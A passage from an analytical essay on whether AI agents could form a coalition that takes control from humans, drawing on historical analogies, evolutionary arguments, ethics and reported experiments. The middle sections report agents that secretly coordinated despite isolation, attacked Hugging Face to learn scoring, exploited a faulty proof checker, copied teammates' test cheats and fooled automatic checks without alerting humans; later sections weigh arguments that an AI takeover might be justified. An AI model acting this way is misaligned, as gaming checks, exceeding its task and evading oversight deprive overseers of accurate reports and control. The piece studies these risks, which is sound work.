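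He answers the point about service with a story. Atlantis is a mid-ocean island with technology like that of ancient Greece and large deposits of coal, oil and gold. Cliffs surround it, so no army can land without permission. When Europeans arrive in 1500, they are too weak to conquer it, so they trade peacefully. For religious reasons, Atlanteans may not learn foreign languages or understand European ideas. They may use guns but not learn how to make them.

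European goods and labour are so useful that the Atlanteans keep buying more. They buy European slaves and hire servants, craftsmen and managers from Europe. By 1800, Europeans outnumber the Atlanteans 100 to 1 and run nearly the whole economy, including its research. Both groups have modern weapons, but the Europeans use them much better. Kokotajlo says that if Hanson's arguments were right, the Atlanteans would still be in control, since the change was gradual and the newcomers began as servants on terms the Atlanteans had chosen. From his reading of history, he thinks the Atlanteans should instead expect to lose their rights, or be killed, long before 1800.

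The strange religious laws stand for an important difference between AI and ordinary colonialism. A colonised people can in principle learn the colonisers' science and catch up, but Kokotajlo assumes that humans could not do the same with AIs however hard they tried.

The story shows convincingly that newcomers who start as servants do not always remain servants. It is weaker evidence that AIs would unite, because Kokotajlo's European newcomers share a language and a homeland, and many are slaves with good reason to hate their masters. AIs might have no comparable identity, and developers could train them to like the people they serve. But the Europeans would not need to be very united, since a few thousand well-placed conspirators could take over while everyone else kept working.

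Colonial history also includes people who gained something by joining the stronger side. The Tlaxcalans fought alongside the Spanish against the Aztecs and won privileges that other native peoples lacked, but they still ended up under Spanish rule. Humans who were useful to one group of AIs might also gain privileges without keeping control of the future.

Kokotajlo thinks developers might be able to stop AIs from coordinating by rewarding them in training for betraying one another. He does not expect this to happen by default. In the example with A and B, such training would increase the maximum humans could get, since the AIs would produce less without humans. But it would also teach AIs to betray their partners, some of whom would be human.

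### Favouritism without an agreement

AIs could exclude humans without forming a coalition, by preferring to deal with other AIs. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, tested this with a method economists use to study hiring discrimination. They showed language models two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a language model, and asked which product a client should choose. They did the same with abstracts of scientific papers.

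*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) describes and reanalyses the final version, which the team published in 2025. That version covered 109 products, 100 papers and 250 film plots. Five models each wrote a description of every item. Each model then chose between the model-written descriptions and the human ones, seeing every pair in both orders. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, while human judges chose them 36 percent of the time.

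An AI might be better than people at writing descriptions. Human judges in the 2024 version also preferred GPT-4's paper abstracts, choosing them 60 percent of the time, so the models' preference for those abstracts may reflect better writing. Better writing is less likely to explain the product results, because the judges preferred the human descriptions. However, the judges were a small group of research assistants, and all the models are now well out of date.

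Żatuchin tested whether each model preferred its own writing to that of other models. After adjusting for how appealing each writer's text was and how much each chooser favoured AI text in general, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance. The study had a 97 percent chance of detecting a 5-point preference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not favour each other either, although the same company made both. Other experiments have found that models favour their own writing, but the effect is often small and may come from a preference for text that seems familiar.

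The results are therefore evidence of a shared preference for AI-written text rather than of loyalty between models. This preference could still harm people. Laurito and colleagues warn that sellers might have to pay for an AI to write their advertisements in order to take part in the market. Sellers without access to the best models might lose business even if their products were just as good. A human seller with access can escape the bias by having an AI write the advertisement, but that would not work if the AIs favoured other AIs rather than AI-written text.

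### Agents that cooperated when nobody asked them to

Stronger evidence about loyalty comes from July 2026, when AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had worked out how to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they worked together to find ways of cheating. About 700 joined the attack, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

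The agents helped each other even when they had little to gain. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for what they called the "collective", and others passed on their notes as their time ran out. METR saw hardly any explicit trades and noticed no agents that took the group's help without contributing. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, 97 were interested in how the test was scored, and 21 cited helping their peers or the group as a reason. Soares's argument is about agents that cooperate after careful calculation, whereas these agents seem to have cooperated partly out of habit.

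The agents did not show humans the same consideration. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some doubted that it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. Some reported problems to the other agents instead.

But one agent refused to join the attack because it looked malicious. Another asked the group whether it could email a researcher to get access to private data. A third vetoed this as manipulation, and the agent that had asked obeyed. So the group could enforce a rule that protected an outsider, but usually did not.

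The agents do not seem to have regarded humans as enemies. METR found that they often tried to fool automatic checks but rarely thought about deceiving people. No humans were on the agents' message board, and some agents wrongly assumed they could not contact a human. A few might have acted differently if they had had an easy way to report problems.

The agents were also mostly near-copies with similar problems, like the workers in Dai's company of copies, whereas theorists imagine a coalition whose members want different things. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the same investigation, notes that one internal OpenAI model was the main one involved and that a second probably accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. Anthropic has found that agents work well together when one can use another as a tool, but still have trouble when they have to treat each other as lasting peers with their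 own goals.

*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes another incident, a few weeks earlier, in which agents left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. The agents identified themselves as coming from OpenAI and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

### When some agents object

A group of AIs will not always side with members that cheat. Clark also summarises an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical problems to solve at a simulated research conference. The agents had a bulletin board, private messages and a library where every accepted proof appeared, and their instructions forbade cheating. After they had solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. The method of exploiting it spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to "solve" the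 other 34.

According to Clark's account, 9 percent of the agents used the trick readily, and another 5 percent did so after hesitating. Some of those who hesitated had watched cheats claim problems that they themselves were trying to solve honestly. Another 62 percent never learned of the trick. The remaining 24 percent refused to cheat and objected. They warned other agents, reported the flaw to the organisers and suggested fixes, and one went on strike.

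So more agents defended the humans' rule than broke it, but they failed to stop the cheating. Nobody was reading their reports at the time, and they had no power to remove false proofs or punish the cheats. An AI coalition could have a similar problem. Even if many of its members wanted to treat humans fairly, they would need some way to restrain the others.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how cheating spreads in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote code for problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and their instructions forbade cheating. In one experiment, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 percent of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had passed then cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

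Seeing a cheat often influenced agents even when the group had rejected it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record. This supports Anderson's conclusion in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, based on the Hugging Face attack and two other cases, that agents that are safe individually are often unsafe in groups. An AI that reliably respects humans when working for one person might stop doing so after seeing other AIs get away with exploiting humans.

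Honest agents could prevent much of the cheating if they spoke up early. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning that named the faulty test and repeated the rule, 12 did, and after two warnings only 2 did. Once agents could see from the record that the cheat had passed, warnings were much less effective, and 82 percent of agents cheated despite being warned.

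Results also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

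## What values a winning coalition would have

Cheating spread among Vaid's agents because it helped them pass the test, even though their instructions forbade it. Something similar could happen on a much larger scale if AIs compete for control of the future. The winning coalition will have the goals and habits that helped its members win, along with any from training that did not hold them back. People who welcome such a coalition often count its success in its favour, while people who fear it think success would select for the wrong traits.

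### Winning and deserving to win

Survival is evidence that a thing suited its surroundings, but it does not show that the thing deserved to survive. Smallpox infected people for thousands of years because it spread easily, and nobody thinks that made it good. Anyone who concludes that a thing was good because it survived must also argue that its surroundings favoured good things.

Some prominent computer scientists seem to skip this step. Jürgen Schmidhuber, for example, finds beauty in being a tiny part of a grander scheme that leads the universe towards higher complexity. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, quotes him and answers that evolution also left people with a craving for sugar and a suspicion of outsiders, and that societies need strong norms to restrain the suspicion.

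The spread of farming is a good test of the idea that winners must be better. According to Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming got more food out of the same land. If a valley could feed 100 foragers well or 1,000 farmers badly, the farmers would outnumber the foragers ten to one in a fight over it. Foragers gradually died, moved away or took up farming, until nearly everyone farmed. Assadi thinks most people would not have chosen this, and calls a future that competition brings about and almost no one would have chosen an "evolutionary future".

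Farming's victory may have been good in the end, because farming later made cities, writing and modern medicine possible. But the farmers won because there were more of them, and they would have won even if nothing good had followed.

Hanson gives selection a more modest role in *Neo Social Darwinism*. Someone who wants a faith, a language or kindness to animals to outlast them needs people or institutions that will survive and keep promoting it. Selection is the main account we have of what lasts, so people can use it to work out how to promote their ends, but not to decide which ends to have. Hanson also suggests that morals can hardly be independent of evolution, since every culture's morals evolved. One reader objected that physics also reached people through cultural evolution, yet its truth does not depend on how it spread.

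Hanson admits that people are bad at telling very important means from ultimate ends, so those who follow his advice may come to treat evolving well as an end in itself. Anyone choosing a successor faces this danger. Suppose a parent wants her children to be kind, but learns that ruthless children do better. She can help them by reducing the disadvantages of being kind, but if she helps them by making them ruthless, she gives up her aim of raising kind children.

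Still, a successor has to last. In The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Hanson warns that humanity is losing the capacity to adapt that once made civilizations robust, and that unless the present world order changes course, a more adaptive successor is likely to replace it. Suppose one civilization creates 1 unit of value per century and collapses after 10 centuries, while another creates 0.2 units per century and lasts for 1,000. The first creates 10 units in total and the second 200. Hanson's demand that a successor be adaptive is therefore reasonable, but lasting longer adds no value if a civilization creates none.

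### What selection might remove

A better argument for trusting the winners is that competition may favour traits people already value, such as cooperation and curiosity. Bostrom considered this view in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) and found it too optimistic. Evolution produced creatures that love, joke and make music, but it might stop doing so once conditions change.

Bostrom imagines uploads, human minds running on computers, in an economy where they can copy themselves freely. An upload that wants only to work will earn more than one that takes evenings off, so it can afford more copies. Music and humour may have lasted among humans partly because they are hard to fake and so signal a healthy mind, but an upload could demonstrate its abilities by letting an inspector test it. Firms might then replace whole minds with specialised modules that do the work without anyone being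 conscious. The result could be a highly productive economy with nobody to benefit from it. Assadi compares the loss of such traits to whales losing their feet.

Hendrycks argued in 2023 that selection will act on AIs whatever their designers intend, because it needs only three conditions: AIs differ from one another, later AIs resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Suppose one firm tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options than the first, because it can do everything the first can and also break the law. If it uses the extra options well, its firm will earn more and other firms will copy it.

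The advantage doesn't need to be large. If law-abiding AIs increase by 5 percent in each round of copying and the others by 6 percent, the others will grow from 1 percent of the population to half of it in about 485 rounds. That would take nearly five centuries at one round a year, but only about sixteen months at one round a day.

When Hendrycks calls such AIs selfish, he means that their behaviour spreads their own kind at the expense of others, as when lions kill cubs that other males have fathered. The AIs need not intend any harm. He also goes through the usual biological explanations of kindness and finds that most of them would make AIs kind to each other and not to humans. One is kin selection. A gene for helping a relative tends to spread when

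r × b > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative, and r measures how closely related they are. Full siblings have an r of one half, so a sacrifice has to bring a brother more than twice what it costs. Two copies of one AI have an r of 1, and selection would favour any sacrifice that gives the other copy more than it costs. Between an AI and a human, r is about zero.

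Reciprocity would also fail once humans had as little to offer AIs as ravens have to offer people. Competition between groups encourages kindness within a group, but chimpanzees that are loyal to their own troop can be merciless to neighboring ones.

This is a strong reason not to expect kindness to emerge on its own. It is weaker as a prediction, because people and other AIs also influence which traits are selected for. If courts catch lawbreaking AIs often enough and shut down all their copies, law-abiding AIs will spread faster. Hendrycks himself sees some hope in better training objectives, something like an artificial conscience, and institutions that let cooperators band together against exploiters.

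### Competition that produces cooperators

In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge questioned whether harsh competition destroys values at all. Plankton compete as fiercely as anything on Earth, in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. One reason is that as a successful species grows in number, other species gain more by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Millidge compares this to a coalition that forms to stop someone from taking over.

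Humans also evolved under competition this harsh. Millidge traces many human values to the advantages they gave. Friendship secures help in hard times, and curiosity leads an animal to better options than the ones it knows. Even anger and envy are useful, since they move people to punish cheats and restrain anyone who becomes too powerful. Cultures later turned these drives into ideas such as justice, duty and liberalism, which allow large groups to work together. A society of competing AIs might arrive at similar ideas, much as octopuses and humans separately evolved eyes.

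Millidge thinks this would happen only under certain conditions, and that capable AIs might remove several of them.

| Condition | How it supports familiar values | How AIs might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Others can unite against a bully | One AI or bloc outgrows all the rest |
| Gains from trade | Cooperation pays | Each AI wants one thing and has little to exchange |
| Possible cheating | Honesty and trust help to prevent it | AIs read each other's minds |
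| Separate agents | Each has to respect the others | AIs merge |
| Limited computing power | Simple rules such as "do not steal" save effort | AIs work out each case afresh |

Several of the changes in the last column might also allow AIs to coordinate better than humans. So the argument that competition produces familiar values applies best to AIs that cooperate about as well as humans do, and it gives less support to a coalition that coordinates better.

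Millidge has some hope even for AIs that merge, because a merged mind has to attract members, and an AI that does not care about paperclips will not want to join one that does. The minds that grow largest might therefore be those with broad and tolerant values, just as liberal societies grew by letting people disagree. One commenter pointed out that merging does not require tolerance. If a mind that wants paperclips absorbs one that wants staples and has 1 percent of the bargaining power, the new mind can weight paperclips at 99 percent and staples at 1 percent. Both parties may gain, but the bargain does not favour anyone else.

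Another commenter thought Millidge had confused two kinds of friendship. People care about their friends for their own sake, even when a friend falls ill and can no longer return favours. An AI might be friendly only because it has learned that this usually benefits it. It could then drop an ally as readily as someone replaces a calendar they have used for five years when a better one appears. Evolution made humans care about friends for their own sake because it could not equip them to calculate the value of every friendship, but it might not have to do the same for AIs.

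Corporations keep agreements, guard their reputations and form alliances, which makes them useful, but hardly anyone cares about a corporation for its own sake. One commenter said that a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another said that competition produced kindness among humans of similar power, but that humans have treated other animals much worse.

Millidge largely accepted these points. He replied that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but does not always do so. He thought cooperation might arise very widely without including humans or reflecting the values people call good.

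### Whether winners could keep their values

In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson predicts that with enough further evolution, humanity's descendants, biological or artificial, will consciously value having descendants above all. He notes that evolution gave humans a jumble of desires, such as for sex, status and sweet food, that used to result in children. These desires lead to children less reliably when conditions change, as contraception shows. A creature that consciously wanted many descendants could work out how to have them in any environment.

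He thinks governments would not prevent this. If a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who were best at winning its approval. He sees no escape unless a strong government stops evolution almost completely, and he fears that a civilization frozen in this way would slowly decay. He allows that competition may have several stable outcomes, and that in some of them the creatures that reproduce most also happen to achieve other good things, but he doubts that this would last.

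Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* recounts a conversation in which someone named Katja worries about AIs that only want to make a profit, and Robin Hanson replies that people already want to make a profit. This is true, but most people want money for something else, such as a house, a holiday or their children's education. Hanson himself predicts that selection would wear away the desire for those other things.

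Many AI researchers instead expect that an AI's values won't determine how well it competes. Suppose one AI wants only to have descendants, and another wants to prove theorems. The second can see that stopping to prove theorems now would leave it with fewer resources later. It can therefore expand exactly as its rival does, for a million years if necessary, and prove its theorems once it is secure. Competition would then favor neither AI's values, since both behave the same way until the contest is over.

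An AI could follow this plan, though humans can't because they die and their children disagree with them. Assadi points out that an AI need not age, that error-correcting codes could preserve a complicated set of values indefinitely, and that an AI could go back to an earlier version of itself if its goals drifted. If some group of humans had chosen those goals at the start, Assadi would say that humanity had chosen its future.

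The plan depends on how much of its resources an AI must use to make sure that its successors share its values. Imagine that two AIs can each grow by 10 percent a round, but one uses 2 percent of its resources each round to check its improved successor with theorems. After 100 rounds, the AI that skips the checks will be about seven and a half times as large as the other. If checking takes only a hundredth of a percent, it will be only 1 percent larger. The unchecked AI may lose its original goals along the way, and it will then have gained very little by its original standards, but in the 2 percent case it will still control most of the resources.

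Exact copies would take almost no effort to check, but an AI that only ever makes exact copies will fall behind rivals that redesign themselves. A new design may not keep the old values even if engineers copy across the part they call the goal, and today's neural networks may have no such part. People who expect competition to go on shaping values also cite history. Countries have founded colonies that later broke away, and some of these became very powerful. The strongest societies today are not the ones that try hardest to keep their members' opinions fixed.

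If they are right, paperclip maximisers will not last either, because an AI that pursues only one goal has to guard that goal against every change. The eventual winners might be more like a species that evolved on another planet. One writer who takes this view guesses that a future under such AIs would be worth about a tenth of one in which humans stay in control.

A coalition that coordinates well could also end the contest. Assadi lists three things that might prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants, a group of powers could agree to avoid them, or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could safely ignore its rivals. If at least one of these is needed to prevent an evolutionary future, the chance that all three fail is the minimum chance of that future. For example, with a 50 percent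 chance that no world government forms, a 50 percent chance that coordination then fails too, and a 40 percent chance that defence is not strong enough either, the minimum is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10 percent.

A winning AI coalition might satisfy the first or second of Assadi's conditions. Its members could agree to stop competing, and the coalition could then keep its values for as long as it liked. Selection would no longer change those values, but it would already have shaped them, because the coalition would be preserving the values it had on the day it won. Assadi makes the same point about humans who gain control of their future only after competition has changed what they want. How long AIs compete before anyone wins therefore matters a great deal. After a short contest, the coalition's values would come mostly from how people had trained its members.

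### What training puts in

Training may produce better values than evolution did. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, compares an AI that seizes the world with a person who uses AI to do so. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty in human ancestors, and people can still benefit from both when nobody is watching. Developers can watch AIs far more closely during training, and they deliberately reward honesty, patience and kindness. Forethought therefore expects AIs to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

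However, the AIs that take over are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose that of 100 humans, 90 have values worth 5 and 10 have values worth −5, and that of 100 AIs, 95 have values worth 8 and 5 have values worth −20. The average is 4 for humans and 6.6 for AIs. But if only those with bad values seize power, a human takeover is worth −5 and an AI takeover −20. The AI takeover is worse, even though the average AI is better, because the AIs' values vary more.

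Forethought then qualifies this argument. Whether someone seizes power may depend more on their respect for rules, property and other people's freedom than on how good their long-term goals are. An AI could want everyone to flourish and take over to bring that about. In the example, suppose 10 AIs fail to learn to leave humans in control, and 8 of them have values worth 8 each while the other 2 have values worth −20 each. An AI takeover is then worth (64 − 40) / 10 = 2.4 on average, much better than −5.

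People who seize power are more likely than others to be ruthless, vengeful or sadistic, and some dictators have enjoyed cruelty for its own sake. Some cruel people might, however, behave better once they were secure and had nothing to gain by hurting others. An AI with strange goals would have no particular reason to torture anyone. It would also be less likely than a human ruler to make disastrous mistakes, although a human who listened to AI advisers could avoid those too. Forethought leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

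Its most important caveat is that future models may get most of their later training from tasks a program can mark, such as writing software, because developers are running out of human writing to train on. These tasks reward an AI for making steady progress, using resources well and doing nothing unnecessary. An AI with these habits could be an excellent colleague, but if it controlled the future, it might keep completing tasks that were no use to anyone. Forethought expects the mix of training to vary by job. AIs that counsel or teach people may get a lot of training in kindness, while those that run factories and shipping may get little.

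This matters for the coalition, because the AIs with the most power could well be those that run factories, laboratories and shipping. As a remedy, developers could train a programming AI in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and reward it both for finishing the work and for treating them well.

Forethought's optimism depends heavily on the models of early 2025, which were polite to the people they talked to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also came from a developer that tries to train good behaviour, and they behaved much more like the task-finishers Forethought describes than the sadists it describes.

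### By-products and deliberate good

Barnett argues that, by utilitarian standards, even AIs with such habits may be about as valuable as humans. An AI will have preferences and try to satisfy them whether or not humans share them, so making AIs share human preferences does not obviously increase total well-being or preference satisfaction. Barnett concludes that, by this standard alone, alignment work may be roughly neutral and could even do harm. He distinguishes loyalty to living people from loyalty to the species, and thinks alignment is much more clearly worthwhile for the sake of the people alive now.

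Alignment would still matter to utilitarians if aligned AIs were more likely to be conscious, but Barnett sees little reason to think so. Octopuses and humans are probably both conscious, and their last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in each, it may arise fairly readily in complex minds. Odd goals wouldn't rule it out, since an AI might get as much satisfaction from a paperclip as a person gets from owning a luxury watch.

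It would also matter if aligned AIs were more likely to fill the universe with happy minds because some humans want that. Barnett replies that few humans want it. Apart from their children, most of the conscious creatures that people bring into existence are animals they intend to eat. Many people would rather preserve a wilderness than use the land to support more happy beings. He expects humans with aligned AIs to spend most of their wealth on comfort for themselves and their families. Whether the AIs producing those comforts were conscious would depend on whether conscious or unconscious AIs did the work more cheaply, as it would in an economy of unaligned AIs. Since AIs learn from human writing, some unaligned ones might also pick up utilitarian ideals.

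Greenblatt, who has argued that an AI would give up very little by sparing humans, disagrees about where most of the value would come from. He expects the well-being of minds that do economic work to be a tiny part of all the good and bad in the future, and nearly all the good to come from people who thought carefully about what is worthwhile and then set out to create it. These people would not have to be typical, because people who never reflect in this way have little use for distant galaxies. Rich people already give away part of their money and spend much of the rest on status, which does not require galaxies. Greenblatt guesses that if humans stay in control, more than half of those distant resources will be used in ways people chose after careful reflection.

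A simple model separates the points on which the two men differ. Let a unit of resources produce 1,000 units of value if someone uses it deliberately to do good, and 1 unit as a by-product otherwise. If humans devote 10 percent of their resources to doing good, their future is worth

0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1 = 100.9.

AIs that devote nothing to deliberately doing good create a future worth 1, about a hundredth as much as the human one. If they devote 5 percent, their future is worth about half as much as the human one, and at 12 percent it is worth more. But if deliberate effort is only twice as productive as accident, the human future is worth 1.1, slightly more than the 1 from AIs that never try to do good.

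Greenblatt's side is more persuasive about productivity. People who breed plants for sweetness get far sweeter fruit than they find in the wild, and there is no obvious reason why aiming for happiness would not likewise produce far more of it. Barnett can accept this and still argue that AIs might be as altruistic as humans, who have not been very altruistic, and that question is much more open. Greenblatt adds that an AI that has seized power is not typical, since its makers presumably tried to give it values that would have prevented this.

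Greenblatt has offered estimates that he calls incredibly unconfident. He guesses that, compared with a future that follows his own considered values, human control would keep about two thirds of the value and AI control about a ninth. A future under AIs would then be worth about a sixth (0.17) of one under humans, well below the 0.53 at which better coordination would make up the difference in the earlier example. These estimates leave out trade with distant civilizations, which he thinks might account for half of the value of AI control.

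One critic guessed that the value of AI control was negative, partly because of the weight the critic gave to suffering. Greenblatt thought the worst possible use of a computer might be about five times as bad as the best use is good. But he saw no convincing story in which AIs would try to cause as much suffering as possible, and he expected accidental suffering to be mild by comparison, for the same reason accidental happiness would be. If he is right about these accidental effects, an AI coalition that never thinks about well-being would probably create a future with value close to zero.

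### What current models prefer

Since so much depends on how altruistic AIs are, it would help to measure what they want. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues, also at the Center for AI Safety, asked language models which outcome they preferred in each of many pairs, then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. Any such function would fit badly if a model chose at random, or if it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The fit was better for more capable models, so their preferences were more coherent.

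The fitted functions also implied rates at which a model would trade one thing for another. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. OpenAI presumably intended neither result. If the answers reflect real preferences, training can leave a model with values that its developers did not choose and had not noticed.

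There are good reasons to doubt that they do. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the preferences models express can change considerably with the format of the question. Forcing a choice can also exaggerate a slight preference. A model that would call two lives equal if the question allowed it still has to pick one, and if it leans slightly but consistently one way over many questions, it will seem to value some lives more than others. The questions are also hypothetical, so the answers may not match what a model would do when lives are at stake.

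The finding about coherence probably matters most for the future. In the research that Hendrycks cites, more capable AIs also resisted changes to their values, so if the trend continues, the members of a coalition will have definite goals and will try to keep them. This makes it more likely that their values will differ from those that competition favors. But the trend is no evidence that their goals will be good, since a model can have a coherent goal as worthless as making paperclips.

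The exchange rates are a much poorer guide. They describe models that are now well out of date, and developers can change a preference in the next round of training, deliberately or by accident. The questions were also about things that matter to people today, such as money and lives. A winning coalition would have to decide what to do with galaxies, and values that agree in everyday cases may diverge on decisions like that.

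Models' behavior can also differ from their stated preferences, and Vaid's agents behaved much worse in groups than alone. A coalition's values would depend on how its members influenced each other and bargained, as well as on what each of them wanted. If 90 percent of the members cared about well-being but the other 10 percent ran the factories and had most of the bargaining power, a survey of the members would be a very misleading guide to the future they would make. It would be more informative to take groups of models trained mainly on economic tasks, give them control over real resources for months at a time, and measure how much they spent on anyone's welfare without being told to.

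## Whether a good future could justify displacing the people alive now

Even if those tests went well, they would not settle whether a coalition of AIs may take over. Suppose researchers gave groups of AIs real resources for months, found that the AIs spent much of them on the welfare of others, and became confident that a coalition of such AIs would make a far better future than humans would. The coalition might still be wrong to take over. Nearly everyone thinks a surgeon does something terrible if he kills a healthy patient and uses the patient's organs to save five others, even though the result is better.

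The coalition could reach the same future by killing people, seizing their property or governments, or winning control through lawful competition. Humans might also decide to hand over control.

### Four routes to the same future

Consequentialists, most famously utilitarians, judge an act by its results. Rights theorists think people have rights not to be killed, robbed or ruled by force, which others must respect even when violating them would do more good. Contractualists, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, think an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. Unlike the parties in Gauthier's contractarianism, Scanlon's want rules they can justify to one another, even if some have little to trade.

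| Route | Consequentialists | Rights theorists | Contractualists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | Right only if the better future requires it | Wrong, except perhaps to avert a catastrophe | Wrong, because each victim can object |
| Seizing property or power | Right if the result is better | Wrong, even if the AIs compensate people later | Wrong if people lose their say |
| Lawful competition | As good as its result | Permissible if humans keep enough to live on | Depends on whether the rules are fair to the losers |
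| Voluntary handover | As good as its result | Permissible for those who agree | Permissible if nobody has a serious objection |

A straightforward consequentialist would have to approve of killing everyone alive now if that were the only way to bring about a sufficiently better future. If 8 billion people have an average of 40 years left, killing them destroys 320 billion years of life. If the coalition's future would contain a million billion more good years than the human one, that loss is about 0.03 percent of the gain. But the coalition would almost always have another way, since it could leave humans the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Consequentialists also have good reason not to let anyone act on this calculation, because anybody planning a massacre can claim that a wonderful future will follow.

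Many rights theorists accept that rights can be overridden when enough is at stake. They might permit killing one innocent person to save a million others. They need not conclude that a wonderful future would justify anything, because the usual examples are about rescuing people who would otherwise die. Someone who would kill one person to save a million can consistently refuse to kill one person so that a million happy people will come into existence.

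Scanlon rejects adding up small benefits in this way. He imagines Jones, a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should not wait for the match to end, however large the audience, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones suffers. Similarly, the pleasures of a trillion future minds would not add up to a complaint as serious as one person's complaint about being killed. But an AI facing deletion could have an equally serious complaint if it is a moral patient. Contractualists would therefore not let humans destroy such AIs just to stay in power.

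Seizing power is a harder case because it can leave its victims better off. The coalition might abolish every parliament and then end poverty. Most people think a foreign power wrongs the inhabitants of a colony by ruling them without their agreement, even if it governs honestly and doubles their income. The same would be true of AIs that overrode human governments. It's less clear that AIs would wrong anyone by settling distant galaxies first, since nobody owns those.

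Lawful competition is the route that people find hardest to condemn. Robert Nozick argued that if people start with fair holdings and exchange them freely, the outcome is just, however unequal it is. The paperclip lovers who slowly came to own half of all wealth would meet this test. But Nozick also held that nobody may take over the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. Suppose a family earns $30,000 a year and spends $6,000 of it on food and energy. If AIs bid those prices up tenfold, the same food and energy would cost $60,000, twice the family's income. Nozick's limit would plausibly apply here, even though no AI had stolen anything or broken a contract.

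Contractualists can go further, because they judge the rules of property as well as what people do under them. The family could reasonably reject rules that let it starve, but it would have a weaker case against rules that only made it less important. Landed aristocrats, for example, lost influence when merchants grew rich, and that loss alone did not wrong them.

### Keeping the choice open

Handing the world to an AI successor could be a mistake even if it wronged nobody. Christiano preferred an aligned AI to a good successor mainly because an aligned AI would keep the choice open. People could take as long as they liked to decide whether to hand over the world, but they could not undo a handover to an unaligned AI.

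Suppose that after long reflection people would reach one of two verdicts on the coalition, and that the two are equally likely. On the favourable verdict the coalition's future is worth 1, and on the unfavourable one it is worth 0.1. A future under human control is worth 0.4 either way. Handing over now is then worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55,

which is better than the 0.4 from never handing over. But people who wait for the verdict can hand over only if it is favourable, which is worth

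0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

So waiting is the best choice, even though the coalition already looks better than human rule.

Waiting can also reduce the future's value. In this example, waiting stops being worthwhile if that loss exceeds about 21 percent, since 0.7 × 0.79 is about 0.55. Delay alone would hardly cause such a loss for a civilization that might last a billion years. People alive now would lose much more from a long delay, because many would die of diseases that AI might cure, but an aligned AI could work on cures without ruling anyone. The more serious danger is losing the chance to choose later. A war might end civilization, or a dictator might use AI to lock in his own values so that nobody could change them afterwards.

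The example also assumes that people would act on a favourable verdict. If they would act on it with probability p, waiting is worth 0.4 + 0.3p, which is more than 0.55 only when p is above one half. Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger who recommended handing off to AIs that revise their values for good reasons, doubts that people would act, since those who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they ought to give most of their money away, rarely change what they do. If an AI proved that humanity should use distant galaxies in some strange way, people might ignore it.

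### The case for AIs that reflect

Bentham's Bulldog wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, which published it in June 2026 as a personal guest post. It argues that AIs could be more virtuous than people as well as smarter, because their designers can aim for virtue and evolution did not. AIs could also decide fast enough to handle threats that develop faster than any human can think. The essay also points to humans' terrible moral record. Nearly every past society oppressed some group or routinely tortured prisoners, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no comparable mistake.

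The essay compares three kinds of future. In an optimal world, AIs use resources according to the correct values. In a compromise world, they follow a fair bargain among reasonable values. In an unguided world, which the essay expects if humans stay in charge, nobody directs resources towards any moral goal. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world is worth less than a tenth of an optimal one, and that an unguided world is worth less than a tenth of a compromise world.

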